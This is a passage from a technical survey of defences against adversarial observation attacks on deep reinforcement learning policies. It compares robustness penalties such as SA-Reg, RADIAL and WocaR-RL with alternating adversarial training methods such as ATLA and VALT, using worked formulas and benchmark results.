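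A robot's policy usually outputs a normal distribution over motor torques, for which total variation is awkward to compute. The program uses another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, because total variation can never exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the spread $\sigma_i$ of each torque doesn't depend on the observation, the output bounds give

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\max\big[(\underline{\mu}_i - \mu_i)^2,\ (\overline{\mu}_i - \mu_i)^2\big]}{\sigma_i^2}$$

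where $\mu_i$ is the mean torque for the true observation, and $\underline{\mu}_i$ and $\overline{\mu}_i$ are its lower and upper bounds. For example, if a single torque has mean 0.2, bounds of 0.1 and 0.4, and a spread of 0.2, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2^2/0.2^2 = 0.5$.

A policy based on $Q$-values always takes the action $a^*$ with the highest value, so a shift matters only if another action overtakes it. The penalty for each state is then

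$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

It stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by a small margin $c$ for all allowed inputs.

In Zhang and colleagues' first results, a gradient attack with a budget of 1/255 cut an ordinary policy's Pong score from 21 to −21, but a policy trained with the penalty still scored 21. On the simulated humanoid, the lowest return under five attacks rose from 884 to 4,690 when training used convex relaxation, and to 6,074 when it used a gradient search with added noise. The humanoid's return without an attack also rose, from 5,271 to more than 6,400 with both methods. On Walker2d, the lowest return under attack rose from 914 to 2,076 with convex relaxation and to 2,468 with the search.

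The search did better even though its code had a fault. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the noise was wrongly scaled, so the search barely moved away from the true observation early in training. They also found that later projects had copied the error. The fault made the penalty weaker than intended, which may have given the policy more freedom to learn the task first.

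SA-Reg penalises a given shift in the action probabilities equally in every state, whether the agent is on open ground or on the narrow bridge. SA-Reg also does nothing to change the policy's route. Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that smoothing the network doesn't directly address weaknesses in the policy itself, which they distinguish from flaws in the network.

### RADIAL: training on the worst action probabilities

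A change of action is harmless if the new action is just as good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, a method that accounts for this by computing the task loss as if an attacker had changed each action probability in the worst direction.

For PPO, the ordinary loss compares the new policy with the one that collected the episodes, through the ratio $r_t = \pi(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$:

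$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[-\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

Minimizing it makes actions with a positive advantage $A_t$ more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The clipping removes the incentive to change the ratio by more than $\delta$. RADIAL adds a second copy of this loss, with $\pi$ replaced by

$$\pi^{\text{wc}}(a|s) = \begin{cases}\underline{\pi}(a|s) & \text{if } A \ge 0\\ \overline{\pi}(a|s) & \text{if } A < 0\end{cases}$$

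where $\underline{\pi}$ and $\overline{\pi}$ are the lowest and highest probabilities that the output bounds allow. Training therefore raises the guaranteed minimum probability of good actions and lowers the maximum possible probability of bad ones. The two copies have weights $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$, so $\kappa$ does the job of $\lambda$.

For $Q$-values, RADIAL penalizes overlap between the range of the chosen action $a$ and the range of each alternative $y$:

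$$\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\cdot\max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\big)$$

Here $Q_{\text{diff}}(y)$ is the amount by which $a$ is better than $y$ on the true observation, or zero if it isn't better. Suppose $a$ is worth 10, with bounds of 8 and 12. An alternative worth 4 with an upper bound of 7 adds $6 \times (7 - 8 + 3) = 12$ to the penalty. An alternative worth 9.9 with an upper bound of 12 adds only $0.1 \times (12 - 8 + 0.05) \approx 0.4$, even though its range overlaps that of $a$, because choosing it by mistake would lose only 0.1.

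On the Atari game RoadRunner, Oikarinen and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 1/255 and attacked them with a budget of 3/255. The policy trained with RADIAL scored 39,560, and the one trained with SA-Reg scored 20,170. They also used ProcGen, a benchmark that generates game levels, to test whether robustness carries over to levels the policy hasn't seen. On new levels of the ProcGen game Fruitbot, an ordinary policy and a RADIAL policy both scored 26.1 without an attack. An attack with a budget of 5/255 cut the ordinary policy's score to 8.5 and the RADIAL policy's to 25.8. On the training levels of Jumper, another ProcGen game, RADIAL reduced the score without an attack from 8.7 to 6.6.

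These attacks are designed only to change the policy's action, not to choose a harmful one, and Oikarinen and colleagues observed that they sometimes raised the score. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested SA-Reg and RADIAL policies on the game BankHeist with a budget of 3/255. Both scored 1,176 under a gradient attack, but only 489 and 508 respectively under PA-AD, an attack that plans ahead. Like a myopic attack, RADIAL's penalty ignores the reward lost to later attacks, because RADIAL computes advantages from an ordinary value function.

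### WocaR-RL: learning a worst-case value

Liang and colleagues designed WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) to account for those later attacks. They illustrate the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are fine without an attacker, but a small deviation near the bomb is disastrous. A defence should therefore teach the agent both to react less to false inputs and to take the safer route.

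The method trains a second critic, $\underline{Q}$, to estimate the return under attack. Output bounds first give the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ of actions that an attacker could induce in the next state $s'$. The critic then learns to match the target

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat{a})$$

This is the recursive equation for the worst-case value, except that the attacker chooses among the actions it can induce instead of among false observations. The program needs only recorded steps of ordinary episodes. Liang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the true worst-case value if the set of inducible actions is exact. Output bounds make this set too large, so the result is a lower limit on that value. The critic is a trained network that only approximates this limit, so its estimate is not a guaranteed lower limit.

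A second term in the loss encourages the policy to choose actions with high worst-case values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wst}} = -\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\underline{Q}(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the route over the narrow bridge earns 10 more reward than a detour, but one wrong action on it incurs a penalty of 100. The ordinary critic assigns the bridge a higher value, but the worst-case critic assigns the detour a higher value if an attacker can induce the wrong action on the bridge. If the network becomes steady enough on the bridge, the wrong action drops out of $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}$ and the bridge becomes the better choice again.

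WocaR-RL encourages that steadiness with a third term, which is SA-Reg with a weight for each state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[w(s)\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)\right], \qquad w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The weight is the difference in value between the best and worst actions, so it is large at critical steps. In Pong, it was highest when the ball was near the agent's paddle. Unlike the gap in Lin and colleagues' timing rule, the weight grows in proportion to the value lost by taking the worst action.

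Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL scored 754 on BankHeist under the PA-AD attack, about 50% more than SA-Reg or RADIAL. On Walker2d, its worst return was 20% higher than that of alternating training with PA-AD, and it used about half as many training steps. The Walker2d robot trained with WocaR-RL learned to lower its body, while the one from alternating training hopped on one leg. Removing the state weights made the HalfCheetah policy less robust.

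### Advis: reweighting ordinary episodes

WocaR-RL has to train an extra network. Andam and colleagues' method, Advis (adversarial importance sampling), estimates the worst-case return directly from the recorded episodes, giving more weight to those that would be more common under attack.

Suppose a policy takes a safe action worth 10 with probability 0.8 and an unsafe action worth 0 with probability 0.2, and an attacker can swap these probabilities. Episodes with the safe action get a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and those with the unsafe action get $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The average return is 8. The weighted average is $0.8 \times 0.25 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 0 = 2$, which is the policy's average return under attack.

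For an episode $\tau_i$ of $T$ steps, Advis multiplies the weights of all its actions, then averages the weighted returns $R(\tau_i)$ over $N$ episodes:

$$\rho(\tau_i) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad \hat{J}(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

The worst-case probabilities come from RADIAL's formula. The penalty can be the negative of the estimate, the squared difference between the estimate and the nominal return, or only the amount by which the estimate falls below the nominal return. None of the three penalties was best on every robot.

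Products of many weights are unstable. Weights of 0.9 at each of 100 steps multiply to about 0.00003, and weights of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000. Andam and colleagues limit the problem by using short stretches of each episode, dividing the weights by their sum and increasing the budget gradually during training. These measures don't remove the estimate's other limits. RADIAL's formula picks a bound for each action separately, so the resulting probabilities need not add up to 1. Reweighting also can't show how much harm a mistake does if it never occurs in the recorded episodes.

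Andam and colleagues compared Advis with five other defences, each used alone, on three simulated robots. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three: 4,111 on HalfCheetah (next best 4,028), 1,569 on Hopper (next best 1,129) and 2,155 on Walker2d (next best 1,624). On Walker2d, however, SA-Reg did better on average over the most damaging 5% of attackers. Advis's robustness on Hopper also came with a lower nominal return, 2,600 compared with 3,555 for SA-Reg. With similar batch sizes, training took 1.7 hours with Advis and 2.2 with SA-Reg.

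### How much the penalties guarantee

A low penalty is useful only if it means that attacks do little damage. In a companion paper, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive limits on the gap between the nominal return $J(\pi)$ and the worst-case return $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$. For SA-Reg, the limit is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{wc}})[s]\big]$$

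Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation, and the average is over the states that the policy visits without an attacker, with early states counting more. Zhang and colleagues (2020) had proved a similar result with the largest total variation in any state instead of the average. Andam and colleagues found that the constant in that result was missing a factor. The correction changes the constant only from 19,802 to 20,000 when the discount is 0.99 and rewards are between −1 and 1.

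The constant is large because the proof covers cases where damage builds up. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards count over roughly 100 steps. An attacker may cause a mistake at each step, and each mistake may lead to worse states for roughly the next 100.

Suppose the average total variation is 0.3. The limit on the gap is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1}{(1 - 0.99)^2} \times 0.3 = 20{,}000 \times 0.3 = 6{,}000$$

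But a return in this task can't be higher than $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ or lower than −100, so the gap can never exceed 200, and a limit of 6,000 guarantees nothing new for a policy like this one. The limit falls below 200 only when the average total variation is below 0.01, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 20 requires an average of 0.001 or less. The result still gives a reason to reduce total variation.

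The limit for RADIAL has two parts:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\substack{s \sim d^\pi\\ a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{wc}})[s]\big]$$

The first part adds up the reward lost through the attacked actions in the states that the policy normally visits, which RADIAL reduces. The second part allows for attacks that lead the agent into other states, and is the SA-Reg penalty with a different constant. This gives a reason for using the two penalties together, but not a better guarantee. With rewards between −1 and 1, the new constant is larger than 20,000 whenever the largest advantage, $A_{\max}$, exceeds about 1, which happens wherever a mistake loses much more than one step's reward.

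For WocaR-RL, the result is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\substack{s \sim d^\pi\\ a \sim \pi}}\big[A^\pi_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big] + \frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{wc}})[s]\big]$$

where $A^\pi_{\text{wc}}$ is the advantage when an attacker is present. Andam and colleagues present this as a justification for combining WocaR-RL's value term with SA-Reg, but it adds nothing to the SA-Reg result. By a standard identity, which they use elsewhere in their proofs, the first term on the right is exactly the gap with its sign reversed. Moving it to the left and dividing by two gives the SA-Reg limit again. The case for this combination therefore rests on experiments.

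A real certificate requires a different calculation. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, add random noise to each observation before the policy receives it. Because they know the noise distribution, they can calculate a minimum level of performance under every attack within a budget. The certificate covers only the noisy policy, and the budget limits the total change over an episode, whereas the attacks on the robots may change every sensor reading by up to $\varepsilon$ at every step. Output bounds can certify single actions, but only in the states where somebody computes the bounds. For this reason Oikarinen and colleagues avoid calling methods like theirs "certified" defences.

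### Adjusting the weight during training

A defender usually chooses $\lambda$ by training many policies with different values. Andam and colleagues' alternative, RaC (robustness as a constraint), adjusts it during training. The defender sets a tolerance $\eta$, such as 20%, and the program tries to maximize the return while keeping the loss under attack below that fraction of the current nominal return. It can't measure the worst-case return directly, so it substitutes the calculated limit on the gap, $C(\pi)$. After each batch of episodes it updates the weight:

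$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda + \nu\,\big[C(\pi) - \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|\big]\big\}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\nu$ is a step size. The weight rises while the limit is above the tolerance and falls when it is below. RaC-SA uses the limit for SA-Reg, and RaC-Radial uses the one for RADIAL. A third version, RaC-Mono, instead requires that no update lower the worst-case return.

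The loose limits are a problem here too. In the worked example, a policy with a return of 50 and a tolerance of 20% would need an average total variation of 0.0005. If training never brings the variation that low, $\lambda$ keeps rising until it reaches the maximum the program allows. Andam and colleagues chose this maximum by searching over values from 0.05 to 1, so in practice it may largely determine the penalty's strength, as a fixed $\lambda$ did before. The final policy is not guaranteed to meet the tolerance, because they also rescale the penalty's gradient to match the task's gradient and estimate the largest reward and advantage from recent episodes.

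A stricter tolerance didn't always help. On HalfCheetah, the return of RaC-Radial under the Robust SARSA attack was 888 with a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. For RaC-SA on Walker2d, the returns at the same three tolerances were 4,858, 4,564 and 1,679. A tolerance of 20% was the most reliable of the three.

### Penalties alone and combined

Andam and colleagues tested the penalties separately and together on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Every policy had two layers of 64 units and trained for 2 million steps. The budgets were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. They then tested each policy against 2,328 attackers trained with Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD under many settings. The table gives the nominal return, then the return under the most damaging attacker.

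| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR-RL, value term only | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
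| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

Walker2d provides the best evidence for combining penalties. Used alone, SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL's value term each give a worst-case return below 600, but adding SA-Reg to either of the others raises it to about 4,000 or more. On HalfCheetah, SA-Reg alone reaches 3,796, so it probably accounts for most of the 4,397 reached when it is combined with the value term. On Hopper, neither combination is clearly better than SA-Reg alone.

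The value term may fail when used alone because an attacker can induce almost any action in the next state if the network reacts strongly to small changes. The worst-case value is then low whatever the policy does now, so the critic gives the policy little guidance. SA-Reg shrinks the set of actions an attacker can induce, which makes the critic's estimates more informative.

Liang and colleagues' published loss for WocaR-RL already includes a weighted form of SA-Reg, so the figure of −89 is not a fair measure of their method. The row that adds SA-Reg is closer to it, although Andam and colleagues note that the released code leaves out the state weights. The two groups also got different results for the value term. Liang and colleagues found that on Hopper, WocaR-RL without its SA-Reg term still did better than alternating training. In the Advis experiments it did worse, with a worst-case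 return of 596 compared with 615 and 869 for two forms of alternating training. Andam and colleagues used many more attackers and also rewrote the code, and either change could explain the different results.

SA-Reg's collapse on Walker2d should also be interpreted with some caution. Zhang and colleagues (2020), using convex relaxation, reported a return of 2,168 under Robust SARSA at the same budget, compared with 803 in the new test. They tried penalty weights up to 1, while Andam and colleagues stopped at 0.1. The higher nominal return in the new test, 6,129 compared with 4,487, is consistent with a weaker penalty, though the attacks and code also differed.

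A RaC method got the best result on each robot in the table, but Andam and colleagues were testing their own methods. RaC also has more settings to search than a fixed penalty, which gives it more chances to produce a good policy. The Advis experiments used the same training length, budgets and number of attackers, so the results are roughly comparable. Advis did slightly better than RaC-Radial on Hopper, but on Walker2d it reached less than half of RaC-Radial's worst-case return.

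No method solved the problem on Hopper. RaC-Radial did best in the table, but it still lost 43% of its nominal return, and SA-Reg on its own lost 68%. RaC-Radial's tolerance was 20%, but that applies to the discounted return, so it is not exactly comparable with the 43% loss. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, whereas a HalfCheetah episode runs to the time limit whatever the robot does. One badly timed mistake can therefore end a Hopper episode and lose the rest of its reward, and a penalty on the average reaction to false inputs may do little to prevent such a mistake.

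## Training on attacked episodes

The methods in this section train the policy on episodes in which an attacker falsifies its observations, whereas a robustness penalty leaves the episodes unchanged. If a false reading makes a robot stumble and it falls twenty steps later, the training data include the lost reward, and the policy can learn to avoid the whole sequence.

### Retraining on gradient-made observations

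The simplest method continues a trained policy's usual training under a gradient attack. At each step, the attack uses the policy's current weights to compute a false observation. The policy acts on that observation, the environment transitions from the true state, and the training algorithm updates the weights. The attack therefore changes with the policy, without a separate attacker that needs training.

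In 2017, Kos took a Pong agent that had reached the best score and continued training it with either random noise or a one-step gradient attack added to every frame. The retrained agents withstood the gradient attack at some strengths, including some greater than those used in training. Training on the gradient attack seemed to prepare agents better than training on noise. Kos called the results preliminary and warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still work.

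Kos also altered one frame by varying amounts in two directions and mapped which action the policy chose at each point. Before retraining, small shifts changed the action, so the map was a patchwork. After retraining, it seemed even more fragmented. This is only one frame, but it suggests the policy had learned to handle particular changes without becoming more robust in general.

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained DQN agents on Pong and Breakout until their scores were close to their best, then attacked each observation with a fixed probability as training continued. At probabilities of 20% and 40%, the score fell for a while and then recovered. At 80% and 100%, it didn't recover before the experiment ended. The recovered policies played almost as well as the original ones when neither was attacked, and better when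 the same kind of attack hit every frame.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that the agent begins to recover once its replay memory, the store of past steps it learns from, holds enough attacked examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because the runs with more attacked frames collected these examples faster but still failed. The clean frames probably also help by letting the agent keep earning reward while it adapts.

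Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a more damaging attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*. The attack follows the gradient towards the action with the lowest estimated value, tries several random distances in that direction, and keeps the false observation that leads to the worst action. They retrained policies for two simple control tasks and two simulated robots.

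Their aim, though, was to train policies that could cope with physical changes, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole, and they tested the policies on those changes instead of on false observations. The idea is that a deceived policy takes bad actions, gets into bad situations and learns to recover from them. The retrained policies did better over a wide range of conditions than ordinary policies trained for the same number of steps. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the gain was largest when the engine was barely strong enough for the climb.

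Zhang and colleagues (2021) later tested this kind of training against false observations. On the Hopper robot, the trained policy earned a reward of 2,755 without an attack and almost as much, 2,681, under a critic-based attack like the one it had trained on. But a learned attacker cut its reward to 291, so its worst case was worse than that of an undefended policy, which earned 636.

### A current case: voltage control

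Gradient-based training is still in use. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applies it to a simulated electricity network with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. Every hour, the policy sets inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries to keep each voltage within 5% of its nominal value. The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value, which is the full width of the permitted band.

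They trained one policy with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and another with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes 20 smaller steps but keeps the total change within the same limit. Both attacks are designed to make the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated value. Training ran for 9,000 episodes, and from episode 1,000 onward, the program replaced the next observation with an attacked version half the time. The table gives the average reward over 50 test episodes (closer to zero is better) and the total number of voltage violations.

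| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| With PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

Training with the iterated attack protected policies against both that attack and the one-step attack. Policies trained with the one-step attack still committed some violations under the iterated attack. Neither defence reduced the reward when there was no attack.

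Against the ordinary policy, PGD lowered the reward less than FGSM did, although Chung and Zhang describe PGD as the strongest attack of its type. PGD did lower the network's estimated action values about twice as much as FGSM, and it caused more violations. It targets actions with low estimated values, which are not always the actions that lose the most reward. An attacker trained on the reward itself might find a more damaging attack than either, as happened on Hopper, but Chung and Zhang did not test one.

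### ATLA: training the attacker and the policy in turn

If a learned attacker defeats a policy trained on gradient attacks, the obvious response is to train against the learned attacker. ATLA, short for "alternating training with learned adversaries", is the method Zhang and colleagues built for this. It repeats two stages:

1. Freeze the policy and use PPO to train an SA-RL attacker against it.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the policy. The program records the false observation, the action and the reward, then updates the policy with PPO.

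The policy's training records contain the false observation because the policy will have to act on false observations once deployed. Training it on the true state instead gave worse results.

Each stage could in principle continue until its network stopped improving. In the experiments, each stage lasted a single batch of episodes, so the attacker and the policy each trained against an opponent that kept changing, and the attacker was never fully trained against any one version of the policy.

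Memory helps in the second stage, when the policy has to infer the true state from a frozen attacker's false observations. If a robot's reported joint angle changes more than its last motor command could have caused, a policy with memory can learn to discount the reading. Zhang and colleagues used a 64-unit LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps.

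They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's return under the most damaging of six types of attack, which together involved hundreds of attackers.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Gradient attack on the critic | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| SA-Reg penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
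| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and SA-Reg | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

ATLA beat gradient-based training on every robot. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the penalty outperformed ATLA without memory on all four robots, although they write that ATLA did better on Hopper and Walker2d. ATLA needed memory to overtake the penalty on those two robots. Combining ATLA, memory and the penalty worked best on every robot. Adding the penalty to ATLA with memory raised the return by about 3,000 on Ant and 2,300 on HalfCheetah, but by only 20 on Walker2d.

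ATLA also trained for 5 million steps instead of 2 million on every robot except Ant, where all methods used 10 million. The extra steps are unlikely to explain its advantage, because Zhang and colleagues found that longer training didn't help ordinary policies under strong attacks.

### PA-ATLA: a smaller job for the attacker

Ant's observation has 111 numbers, so ATLA's attacker has to choose 111 changes at every step, and it probably didn't learn to do this well. The attack that cut the memoryless ATLA policy's reward to 33 was the same type as the one used in the policy's training, but it was trained separately and tuned more thoroughly.

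PA-ATLA keeps the two alternating stages but replaces the attacker with Sun and colleagues' PA-AD. PA-AD's network only has to choose a target action, which on Ant means choosing 8 numbers instead of 111.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, reran both methods, in most cases with an added SA-Reg penalty. PA-ATLA had the better worst-case return on Ant (2,700 to 2,408). ATLA did better on HalfCheetah (3,504 to 3,235), Hopper (1,806 to 1,020) and Walker2d (2,359 to 1,625), whose observations have only 11 or 17 numbers. An attacker that is stronger for testing therefore isn't always better for training, and PA-ATLA makes most sense when observations are large.

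### Why alternation can cycle or stall

Alternating training is meant to produce a policy that does well against its own worst attacker, but it doesn't always succeed. A small example shows why. A robot comes to a fork where the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A sign points to the goal, but the attacker can reverse it. The robot earns 10 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one.

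A policy that trusts the sign earns 0 once the attacker learns to reverse it. With that attacker frozen, the policy learns to do the opposite of the sign and earns 10. The attacker then learns to leave the sign alone, and the policy earns 0 again. The policy then goes back to trusting the sign, and the cycle repeats. A policy that ignores the sign earns 5 on average against any attacker, but training doesn't favor it because another policy can earn 10 against each frozen attacker.

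At the end of each policy stage, the run looks like a complete success because the policy earns the maximum reward against the attacker it has just trained with, but it earns nothing against the next one. Half of the time, it would also fail with no attacker present, because it has learned to disobey a correct sign. Small updates make these swings more gradual but don't necessarily stop them.

Zhang and colleagues report that ATLA converged reliably in their experiments, although robustness rose and fell during training. At five evenly spaced points in training, their best Walker2d policy earned rewards of 882, 1,744, 739, 2,550 and 3,239 under the Robust SARSA attack. The Hopper policy's reward fell from 3,181 at the fourth point to 2,244 at the end. Cycling could cause such dips, but so could the noise of reinforcement learning. Either way, the last version of a policy may not be the best,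 so a defender should save several versions and test each one.

A run can also settle on a weak attacker. If the policy has learned to resist the current attack and similar ones, small changes to the attacker's network don't affect the reward. The attacker then has nothing to learn from, even if a very different attack would succeed. Training looks stable because neither side is improving. Nakanishi and colleagues found that resetting the attacker to its initial weights every few steps made the results of their method slightly more stable, and they suspect that this keeps the attacker from getting stuck.

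An attacker that learns too quickly can leave the policy earning almost nothing whatever it does, so the policy can't tell good actions from bad ones. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that alternating between training the attacker and training the policy is difficult in practice because the two have to improve at matching speeds to reach a narrow balance point.

### VALT: an attacker that needs no episodes of its own

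ATLA needs many episodes because PPO learns only from those the current policy has just produced, and training the attacker takes episodes beyond those used to train the policy. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from old steps kept in a replay memory. One of these, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains a policy and a critic together and rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random.

Nakanishi and colleagues' method, VALT (virtual alternative training), adds an attacker to SAC without giving the attacker any episodes. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's reward, so the attacker doesn't need its own critic. If the agent's critic gives the value of each action under attack, the negative of that value measures how useful it is for the attacker to induce that action.

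Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the critic learns to match the target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s} \sim \nu(\cdot|s')}\big[V(s',\hat{s})\big], \qquad V(s,\hat{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $V(s,\hat{s})$ is the expected return when the true state is $s$ and the policy acts on the false observation $\hat{s}$. The program draws steps from the replay memory and calculates how the attacker would have changed each next observation. Because the target includes the critic's estimate for the next state, the value estimates for earlier steps come to include the damage from later attacks.

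WocaR-RL also trains a worst-case critic on recorded steps, but it assumes the worst action that the output bounds allow. VALT's attacker is less extreme. It starts from random noise $p$ within the budget and shifts towards more damaging observations:

$$\nu(\hat{s}|s) \propto p(\hat{s}|s)\,\exp\big(-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how far it shifts. If noise would present two false observations equally often, and they lead to returns of 10 and 8, the attacker picks the more damaging one 88% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 55% of the time with $\alpha = 10$. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that this softer attacker makes training more stable, because a small change in the critic's estimates no longer makes the attacker jump from one observation to another.

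One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a small attacker network to imitate this formula. The other, VALT-EPS, has no attacker network. With a fixed probability, it uses a short gradient search to find a damaging observation, and otherwise it uses random noise. In both versions, the policy receives only the false observation but learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly in the true state.

The fairest comparison is with SAC-PPO, an alternating method that Nakanishi and colleagues built from a SAC agent and a PPO attacker. The table gives the worst average return under any of their attacks, followed by the training length in millions of environment steps.

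| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | −51 (1) | 2,979 (0.5) | 337 (1.5) | −1,953 (3) |
| SAC with SA-Reg | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| SAC-PPO, alternating | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |

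VALT used 4 to 11 times fewer steps than the alternating method, and at least one version of it did better on every robot. The saving comes from removing the attacker's episodes, since VALT needs at least as many steps as ordinary SAC. Each step takes more computation, especially in VALT-EPS, which runs a gradient search during every update.

There is mixed evidence that VALT makes policies more robust than a penalty does. VALT was clearly better on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d, SAC with the SA-Reg penalty did slightly better than either version of VALT. On Ant, a PPO policy trained with the same kind of penalty reached 3,196, though it needed 10 million steps. The Hopper results are weak evidence either way, because ordinary SAC was already hard to attack there.

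The true worst case may also be lower than these figures. VALT-EPS did worst under a plain gradient attack on its own critic on HalfCheetah and Ant, as did VALT-SOFT on Ant. This suggests that the learned attackers were poorly trained. Alternatively, a critic that has learned the return under attack may be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one.

Another problem with off-policy training is that the replay memory holds steps from older policies, which visited different states. The defender also has to decide how many of the new episodes to attack. On Ant, attacking all of them made VALT-SOFT too pessimistic and ruined the training, whereas attacking half generally worked well.

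### Physical and action disturbances

A related method disturbs the robot itself instead of its observations. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) alternated between training a policy and training an adversary. As Pattanaik and colleagues describe it, the adversary applies its own control actions to push the agent into bad states, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The method was meant to prepare the policy for changes in quantities such as mass and friction.

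The alternation is the same as in ATLA, but the policy's task is easier because its observations stay accurate. Training against pushes therefore gives the policy no practice at acting on false observations.

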